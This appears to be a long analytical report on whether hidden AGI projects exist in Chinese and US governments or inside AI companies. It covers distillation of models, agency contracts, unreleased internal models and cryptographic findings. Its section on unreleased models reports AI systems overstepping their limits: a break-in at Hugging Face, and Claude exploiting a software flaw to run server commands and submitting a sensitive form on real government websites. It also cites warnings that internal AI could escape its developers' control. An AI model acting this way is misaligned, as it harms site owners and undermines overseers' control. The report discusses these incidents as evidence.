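China: Technosphere does not identify the model Tianji is based on, but reports that Tianji can work with DeepSeek. DataExa offers versions of Tianji with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters. Alibaba has published Qwen models in the first three sizes, and Tsinghua University published GLM-130B in 2022. Given these similar sizes, Tianji may use public weights, but size alone cannot establish a model's origin. MilClaw, which DataExa launched in March 2026, is a clearer case of building on public code because it is a military version of the open-source agent program OpenClaw.

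### Learning from closed American models

Chinese military researchers also use distillation to learn from American models that they cannot download. They have a larger "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then use its outputs to train a smaller "student" model that they control.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on military uses of distillation. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases itself. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carried the findings, which include two cases with a named American teacher:

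- **PLA Unit 96941:** This military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing wanted help with sensitive source code, but its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could then run entirely inside military networks.
- **North University of China:** Researchers at this university, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial training data. They used the data to train a model that classifies text for social media monitoring and content moderation.

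Other papers describe distillation without naming an American model. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Science used it to fit a target-recognition model onto battlefield hardware for simulated operations at sea. These papers are good evidence that the military wants small models, but not that it copies American ones.

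Distillation is only partly an example of building on public models, because the public can use GPT-3.5 and Claude as services but cannot download their weights. A student model can learn selected skills from such a service but does not become a full copy. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they learn from.

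The civilian sector does far more of this. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 2026) carried a second Reuters review, which covered more than 300 mostly civilian documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. In the government documents that Reuters saw, Chinese authorities encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

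American agencies describe the practice much more harshly. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). In July, Moonshot had denied a US government allegation that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

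The warning concerns companies, not military laboratories, but the PLA notices in the table name models from five of the six companies, all except StepFun. If the agencies are right, a PLA unit that downloads one of these models may also benefit from the closed American models that helped train it.

### Visits to Zhipu

An annex to the House committees' report also described several visits to Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing, the latest in August 2026. The committees identified the visitors as people associated with the First Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which they understood to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

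According to IANS, the report did not describe what the visitors discussed. They may have wanted help adapting GLM, early access to a new model or advice on defending their own networks. The visits are reasonable evidence of contact between military hackers and a leading AI company, but not of a joint AGI project. Even in a close partnership, Zhipu would build the models and the military would use them.

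### Sources with a cause

Most of the people who assembled this evidence also argued for a policy. Cheung called for stronger oversight of open models in a 2024 article. McFaul and Bresnick want the United States to limit China's access to advanced chips. The House committees' chairmen compare Chinese AI models to the Huawei equipment that American telephone companies had to remove, and want to keep the models out of federal contract work. Reuters did not campaign for a policy, but it relied partly on the Jamestown Foundation's document collections.

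These aims give the writers a reason to make Chinese military AI sound dangerous, which may have influenced some of their language. Cheung, for instance, calls ChatBIT powerful based on the comparison with Vicuna. CSET's requests are also hard for outsiders to check, because the originals are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them.

On AGI, however, this bias makes the evidence more convincing. These writers describe translation, targeting, surveillance, cyber training and medical paperwork, even though a secret Chinese military project to build AGI would have been the most alarming thing they could report and would have helped their case for restrictions.

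### Other countries

These investigations all focused on China, so they cannot show whether armies in Russia, Iran, India or Europe do the same. It would be surprising if none did, because the models are free and a university department could do the technical work.

The United States has at least one publicly announced example. Meta announced in November 2024, days after the ChatBIT story, that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. One contractor, Scale AI, introduced a fine-tuned version called Defense Llama. Separately, the American military buys access to companies' closed models.

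Probasco and colleagues mention the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta only for comparison, as other AI systems that support military decisions. They do not trace the models these systems use. The examples show that several countries want AI for the same narrow military jobs, but not that they build it from public models.

### Whether anyone asks for AGI

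None of the tenders, papers and patents described above has AGI as its stated aim. The most ambitious are aimed at building systems that combine many sources of information to advise commanders. Such a system could be very useful in a war and still be unable to do most of what an educated adult can.

Adapting public models for limited uses fits the view, which some analysts dispute, that Beijing puts practical uses ahead of AGI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. The three CSET researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on gradual gains, according to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*.

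Dawn cites a 2023 CSET paper that counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published work related to general AI. But the military projects above do not appear to be part of a plan to turn ChatBIT or DeepSeek into general AI.

### What open tenders leave out

This evidence is limited because public documents leave out whatever someone decided to hide. CSET's collection contains no classified documents. The PLA published its requests partly to attract companies that had never worked with it, so it chose projects it was willing to describe to strangers.

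It also contains no request for a major weapons system, although China develops missiles, warships and fighter aircraft. A set of 9,000 requests that omits all of those could easily omit a secret AGI programme too.

The formula from the first section shows that finding no sign of a covert AGI programme in the tenders is only weak evidence against one. Suppose that the prior probability of a covert Chinese AGI programme is 10%, and that such a programme would have a 5% chance of showing up in an open tender. Finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 9.5%. The 5% is a guess, but it would have to be far higher for finding nothing to change the estimate much.

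Public sources may also become less informative. The requests CSET studied have already disappeared from the internet, and Chinese officials who know that American researchers read their notices have a reason to publish fewer. The House committees received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so American officials know at least some things about Chinese AI that the public does not.

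The tenders are more useful for judging how far a hidden programme could have got. If the PLA had its own model that was much better than DeepSeek and shared it widely, its units would have little reason to keep asking contractors for DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick write that, as far as they know, Chinese companies, not the government, develop the country's most capable models.

A secret programme might not share its work, so a military hospital's request for DeepSeek is almost no evidence against one. Nobody would give a hospital access to the country's most secret AI. The request for a cyber range is stronger evidence, because cyber units do secret work every day and would be among the first to benefit from a better model. Their interest in a free commercial one suggests that they had nothing much better in 2025. This is evidence against a powerful military model in general use, but hardly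 any evidence against a small, isolated project that has not yet produced anything worth sharing.

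## The case that governments depend on the companies

Sceptics think that no government has a secret model better than the best ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They argue that frontier AI takes money, hardware and scarce researchers, and that the companies have most of each. They add that armies and spy agencies act like customers who need the companies' products.

This position is compatible with some government secrets. An agency may have the world's best tool for one narrow job, or a version of a company's model with fewer restrictions. It may also see a new model before the public does, but early access does not put it ahead of the company that made the model.

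Most of the evidence is American, because Washington's dealings with AI companies have produced contracts, lawsuits and leaks.

### Money, chips and people

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between company and government spending because they are from different years, the Pentagon's may leave out classified work, and much of the companies' money pays for serving customers, which a secret project would not have to do.

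Even so, a government would struggle to match the companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* put the companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost 20% of federal discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year). A hidden programme a tenth as large would cost $30 billion a year.

The agencies are also short of hardware. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies had not set aside enough money for data centres that could house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA and the NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, which ran mostly on Amazon's cloud. Congress still had to approve the money,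 and the new data centres would then take a long time to build.

An agency that cannot run the companies' newest models is unlikely to have trained a better one. But a separate project might have had its own chips without the reporters' sources knowing. The $9 billion request also weakens the hardware argument for the future, since it is just below the $10 billion to $100 billion range that the Effective Altruism Forum post gave for a secret breakthrough. Officials want the chips to run company models, but the same chips can train new ones.

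Most of the energy, defence and security specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They thought the research moved too fast and needed quicker decisions about staff and money than officials could make. Some of the doubters worked in government.

The argument assumes that AGI requires computing on the companies' scale. Researchers at CSET are less sure, noting that DeepSeek rose to prominence with less time and computing power than its rivals. They suggest that better algorithms or different designs could also lead to AGI. A route that needs less computing would help a secret state laboratory, but it would also help the companies, which have more people looking for one.

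### Agencies as customers

An agency that buys a company's model may still have a better one, since it might buy the model for routine work or as cover. The strength of a purchase as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the government had no secret model than if its cyber and intelligence units were already using one clearly better than the companies'. Expensive or embarrassing purchases are the strongest evidence, because few agencies would make them just for show.

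Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A presidential order in June 2026 had put the agency's director in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny. Developers may give the government such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and excludes open-weight models.

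The NSA would need access for this work even if it had a better model of its own, so it would probably make the request either way. The same applies to Jim Himes's call for early access in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). As the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, Himes is better placed than most to know about a secret model, but anyone protecting one would also call for early access.

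The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos is much harder to explain as cover. The Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved in February to cut it off. Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the NSA used Mythos Preview anyway. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House chief of staff authorised this as a way around the chip shortage, because Mythos could run on older chips. The agency also accepted a ban on using the model on Americans' data.

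Then in June, the administration's own export controls on Anthropic cut off parts of the NSA from the newer Mythos 5, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported. The administration later lifted the controls. An agency with a better model in general use would have had little reason to put up with these disruptions.

**ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.** The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for AI tools, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT at the end of August 2026 and announced Elon Musk's xAI model, Grok, on the same day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The military's ChatGPT is for unclassified planning, logistics and paperwork, and more than three million people may use it, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Like the Chinese military hospital's request for DeepSeek,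 this is almost no evidence about a secret model, because nobody would share one so widely.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They expand OpenAI's two-year deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, and one clause asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

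Whether OpenAI signed matters little to the question of dependence, because the Pentagon evidently wanted the clause. The Pentagon could have downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it to remove most of its refusals without asking anyone. It negotiated with OpenAI instead, which suggests it wanted abilities it could not get from an open-weight model. But a military with a secret model would also want its everyday tools to work without refusals, so the clause is only slight evidence that the Pentagon has no such model.

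In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the leading laboratories, announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside secure government facilities for spy agencies and the Pentagon. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that security clearance is a bigger obstacle than chips. A government would need secure computers whether it used its own secret model or a company's, so the plan is equally consistent with both. Once the cloud is running, outsiders will find it harder to tell which kind of model the agencies are using.

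The table below gives a guessed probability for each case, starting from a 10% chance that the government is using a better secret model. The guesses are meant only to show which conduct matters most.

| Conduct | Chance if a better secret model is in use | Chance if there is none | Probability of a secret model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA asks for all models | 85% | 95% | 9.0% |
| NSA keeps using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban | 30% | 70% | 4.5% |
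| Agencies seek $9 billion in chips to run company models | 40% | 70% | 6.0% |
| ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Pentagon asks OpenAI for fewer refusals | 50% | 60% | 8.5% |
| CoreWeave and Leidos plan a classified cloud | 80% | 80% | 10% |

Treating the six as independent would lower the probability to about 2%. That is too low, because the use of Mythos and the chip request partly reflect the same shortage. A figure of 3% or 4% would be more reasonable.

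Like the Chinese tenders, this evidence does little to rule out a small project that the rest of the government does not know about.

### The NSA and code-breaking

If any agency has a secret lead, it is most likely the NSA in code-breaking, where it has decades of experience and classified tools. Even there, the companies seem to have surprised it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. It says the news "spooked" the agency and the administration asked the companies to pause this work. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputes reports that it requested a pause.

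The NSA's alarm is weak evidence about who was ahead. The most obvious explanation is that the agency had no AI mathematician of its own as good as the companies', but it might also have been alarmed because the companies were about to find weaknesses that it already knew about and was using.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. So the government probably sees some systems that the public never will. This could be one source of the rumours about secret government AI, but the companies built these systems.

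### Secret programmes that did exist

Governments have run secret AI programmes. In 2018 The Japan Times carried a Reuters report on several classified American efforts to predict launches of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The programmes had attracted almost no attention, and the few public details appeared in the Pentagon's budget in dense jargon. More than half a dozen sources, including US officials, described the work to reporters.

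Reuters wrote that such systems would be able to "think for themselves", which in context meant searching satellite images and other data for signs of launch preparations faster than people could. The programmes show that a hidden actor can exist, but they aimed to build a warning system, and nothing in the report indicates that they used public code.

*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a better example of an early lead. In 2019 the Silicon Valley firm Rhombus Power worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency on an operation against fentanyl trafficking. It analysed unclassified data, mostly from the internet and the dark web, and found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts working alone. It also used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases.

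Officials boasted about the operation's results, but the use of generative AI stayed out of the news for almost five years. This supports the believers' view that agencies can adopt a technology long before the public hears about it.

The agency's lead was still modest. ChatGPT made text generation popular, but OpenAI had already published GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly fluent text, in 2019. The agency's advantage was finding an early use for a known kind of tool, which it got from a private company.

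The CIA later built Osiris, an assistant that thousands of analysts use to summarise unclassified material. It runs on models from several commercial suppliers. The CIA's chief technology officer said the agency was trying all the major models because they kept overtaking one another. He would not say whether it was using generative AI for anything important on classified networks, so its secret work could have been more advanced.

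States can lead in narrow tasks because they have data that companies cannot get and problems that few others need to solve. For example, the US agency that analyses satellite images asked for a new type of generative model in December 2023 because existing ones could not handle basic geography. Intercepted messages and spy satellite images are ideal for training a system to spot launchers, but much less useful for building one that can also write software, learn a new job and prove theorems. General ability has so far come from training on huge amounts of varied data with huge numbers of chips, and the companies are ahead in both.

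### Calls for a state project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which cites this recommendation, suggests that the Department of Energy would probably run such a project, while AI companies would supply much of the expertise in a public-private partnership.

The advice to start a project suggests that none existed, but the commission's members, like the specialists interviewed for the study, might not have known about one. The advice also dates from 2024 and 2025, so a government could have acted on it since.

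All the specialists consulted about secrecy for the study, from intelligence officers to energy experts, agreed that the United States could not hide the project's energy use from its adversaries. Intelligence specialists said that spreading the work across several states would not solve the problem, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. If they are right, the United States could classify a full-scale project but could not hide its existence, at least from China. They were talking about a gigawatt-scale data centre, so their conclusion does not apply to a small laboratory that adapts downloaded models.

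Opponents of a state project also assume that rivals would know about it, since they warn that rivals could retaliate. In a 2025 policy paper, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned that an American attempt to control superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

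In 2025 the government did not even have a clear view of the companies' work. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that, according to a former researcher, officials didn't really know what was going on in the laboratories. The 2026 testing scheme has since given the NSA a better view.

### What Beijing wants

China's government could also have a secret model, but official policy supports the analysts who think the government puts practical uses ahead of AGI. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists mining, work at height and emergency response among the priorities for 2026–2030. China has also set up more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. The Wire China's *China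 isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a US–China race misleading.

Official statements are weak evidence about a covert programme, because a government hiding one would also talk about mines and hospitals. Spending is more informative:

- **AI:** The state launched an $8.4 billion AI fund in January 2025, according to WMAL (2025), an American radio station. Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years.
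- **Robots and other technology:** AI for robots is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, Chan told Congress.
- **Chips:** The government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in extra subsidies for semiconductor companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

Chan compares only China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. He adds that Chinese AI companies have far less computing power and capital than their American rivals. A covert laboratory would have to compete with them for scarce chips.

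Other analysts think AGI is a real goal of the Chinese state. CSET's researchers write that the national government shares this goal with DeepSeek and other companies. The Jamestown Foundation traces the goal from a 2017 national plan through local programmes, including Beijing's in 2023 and Shanghai's in 2025. It argues that practical uses and advanced research support each other, so a long list of applications does not show that the government has no interest in AGI.

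Part of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese term that the Jamestown Foundation translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a system with many uses that need not match a human mind. In *An anon asks the question*, ChinaTalk's dialogue about the disagreement, the believer points to AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong. The sceptic replies that the details of these initiatives are mostly about areas such as healthcare and urban management, and that one ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse.

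More recent statements give the believers some support. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The post also says that the company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. The warning suggests that people close to the leadership take very advanced AI seriously, but Zhipu is the one trying to build it.

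Both sides of the debate say the Chinese state relies on companies for its best models. Even in the Jamestown Foundation's account, the government builds computing centres and funds research, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into large-scale systems. The state also has considerable power over AI companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports and that a provincial party committee screened its potential investors. Beijing could order a company to keep its best model secret, so it has less need for its own secret laboratory.

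## The case that the hidden work is inside known companies

AI companies also hold back models without any government order. Some people think the most important hidden work happens at well-known companies, where staff use unreleased models every day. This view has the most direct evidence, because the companies have confirmed much of it themselves.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. One proposal under debate was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

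The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is their impression rather than a measurement. Employees who want to slow things down have a reason to stress how strong the models are, and companies that sell AI lose little if people believe the models are that strong. But in the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the gap exists. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

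### Results credited to internal models

The clearest results are in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The model failed, but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, said the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

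Just over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also released millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mills reports that Alpöge, too, used an unreleased research version.

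Anyone who had used the August result to judge Anthropic's internal models would have been badly wrong by November. Although the company had been open about what its model could do, that information was out of date within about 100 days.

The proof does not show how far the internal model is ahead of the public ones. Measuring that would require giving a public model the same problem and computing time, and help from the same expert. The proof also does not show that the model is an AGI. By the well-educated-adult standard from the first section, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score.

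According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems. That is better evidence of broad mathematical strength than a single theorem, which might depend heavily on months of effort on one question. Knowing how many problems the model failed to solve would be more informative still.

Unreleased models have also come to public attention by misbehaving. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did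 not name the agencies publicly.

These incidents suggest that outsiders may find traces of a hidden model if it can act on the internet. A covert programme could keep its model offline, but the model would then be less useful and harder to test on real tasks.

### The cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear which research the agencies meant. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) partly clarified this in a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "in recent months, while testing unreleased models".

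The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

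The companies therefore seem to publish less when a result is more dangerous. If so, their public announcements understate what their internal models can do, at least in security.

It is hard to tell how serious the threat is. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" in its own notice, but it had also signed a statement with the other two bodies that found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

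Both descriptions could be right, because a mathematical weakness can be real without being practical to exploit. Suppose breaking a cipher takes 2^128 steps, and somebody finds a method that takes 2^110. The new attack is about 260,000 times faster, but a machine performing 10^18 steps per second would still need around 41 million years. Cryptographers would be alarmed anyway, because further improvements often follow the first.

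The companies' behaviour suggests they take the findings seriously. They had planned to switch their own systems to newer encryption standards several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Moving early takes money and effort, so it is more convincing than a warning.

Both companies found weaknesses at roughly the same time without working together, so neither seems to be far ahead of the other, and a third laboratory with similar resources might find them too. The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models, not only their internal ones, to prevent help with new attacks, so they may think that models already on sale could do some of this work with enough effort.

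If the weaknesses had leaked before anyone took credit for them, a secret NSA system would have been an obvious but wrong explanation.

### How a gap opens

A new model spends months inside a company before anyone else can use it. The developer trains it on a very large body of data, then on tasks with rewards for success. Staff can try early versions during training. The company then tests what the model can do, how people might misuse it and whether it behaves as intended. Meanwhile, staff use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. The company may then offer the model to a few partners and later to the public, or it may not release it at all.

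A company that delays releasing a model can still benefit from using it internally. A model that speeds up research helps build the next one, even if customers never pay for it.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a delay of about seven months. The current delay is much harder to estimate, because outsiders rarely learn when a model first became useful to staff. Anthropic's August and November mathematical results came either from one research version that stayed internal for at least three months or from at least two unreleased versions. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2.

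A delay of a few months can mean a small lead or an enormous one, depending on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that the longest task a company's best model can finish doubles in length every *D* months, and that the company releases each model *L* months after staff start using it. Then:

length of internal model's longest task ÷ length of public model's longest task = 2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

With a delay of four months and a doubling time of four months, the internal model can handle tasks twice as long as the public model can. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and the delay stays the same, it can handle tasks 16 times as long. These numbers are only illustrative.

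The same reasoning came up in the forum debate on secret intelligence explosions. The original poster expected progress to look smooth to people inside the companies and jumpy to outsiders, who see only the releases. A commenter replied that faster growth in capabilities need not feel sudden if it is still predictable, and that slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough, which reduces the value of a private lead.

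According to the author, companies have mostly built in public so far because their founders like it, famous products attract good staff, and investors want to see users. But a company could sell weaker models to pay for a stronger one that it keeps to itself. Anthropic already does something like this openly with Model 2.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns of two dangers when companies use their AI systems internally. Systems that automate AI research could improve unobserved until their developers lost control of them, and a company could gain great power before the rest of society noticed. Apollo recommended, among other things, that companies set rules for who may use a model internally and share key information with selected outsiders, including governments. The events of 2026 support the report's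 premise that the strongest systems spend a long time in internal use. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither danger has materialised.

### What companies have to report

California has the most direct rule on internal models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. They must assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of such models and send summaries to a state agency. They must also publish a general account of how they manage these risks, but they have to publish a report on a specific model only when they make it available to others.

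The EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. A model used only for a company's internal processes can also fall outside the Act if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that writes most of a company's product code is "essential".

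| Scheme | What companies report | Who receives it | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | The summaries and incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests |
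| EU AI Act | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | European Commission | Trade secrets and other sensitive information |
| White House framework (voluntary) | The model itself, up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners | Government reviewers | The framework, the tests and the threshold for inclusion |

A regulator may therefore know about an internal model that the public has never heard of, but may still learn little about it, because a risk summary need not describe how the model works or everything it can do.

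### The White House's private rules

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures. The best-documented part is the voluntary review framework from the previous section. Officials finished it on time but would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order behind it keeps the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for inclusion classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

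A few details became public. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, not early ones.

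That advice doesn't clearly cover a model that the company never plans to release, because a review timed to a release would have no obvious starting date. Such a model may be the company's strongest. The NSA sees some unreleased models, but the public can't tell whether it sees the strongest ones.

Critics found the secrecy alarming for other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review whose terms they did not know. But a Semafor columnist argued that the government was not hiding much because there was not yet much to hide. In both accounts, the secret is how officials plan to examine the companies' models, and nothing in these reports suggests that the government has a model of its own.

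Outside auditors may soon learn more. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

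### How well this fits the original claim

The companies fit two of the four statements from the first section well. They are openly trying to build AGI, and their internal models are at least as good as anything the public can use. Nobody else suspected of hidden work has shown comparable results.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit the other two statements well, because they are not hidden actors. The public knows their work exists but not what it contains, much like a classified programme that officials acknowledge. Both companies regularly announce results from models they won't release.

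The known companies' strongest models are proprietary, and a developer with a better model of its own has little reason to start from one that anybody can download. People who believe that "they have something much stronger than they show us" are right about these companies, but that is not evidence that the stronger models came from public code.

### Stealth companies

A company in stealth hides its product, and sometimes its existence, until it is ready to launch. Safe Superintelligence is a well-known partial example, because it kept its methods secret but made its name, founders and goal public from the first day. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two partners in 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had not released a model.

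A smaller company could fit the original claim much better. Its founders might keep the project secret, and they would have good reason to start from public weights because they could not afford to train a large model from scratch. With little or no revenue, the company would be exempt from California's rule on internal risk summaries. If it sold nothing in Europe, the EU's rules would hardly apply to it either. Outsiders would also be unlikely to notice a team of a few dozen people.

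Such a company would find it much harder to satisfy the fourth statement, that the hidden actor has made progress. It would start with a model weaker than the best public ones, which are themselves weaker than the models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. To lead the field, it would have to close both gaps with a fraction of those companies' money, while they used their internal models to help build the next ones.

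## How far public code and weights would carry a hidden project

A secret laboratory could start from a public program designed as a general mind, or from a downloadable language model that a company has already trained. Programs of the first kind have achieved very little in decades of work. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best ones on sale, but a laboratory would need far more than a downloaded model to get ahead of those.

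### Mind.Forth

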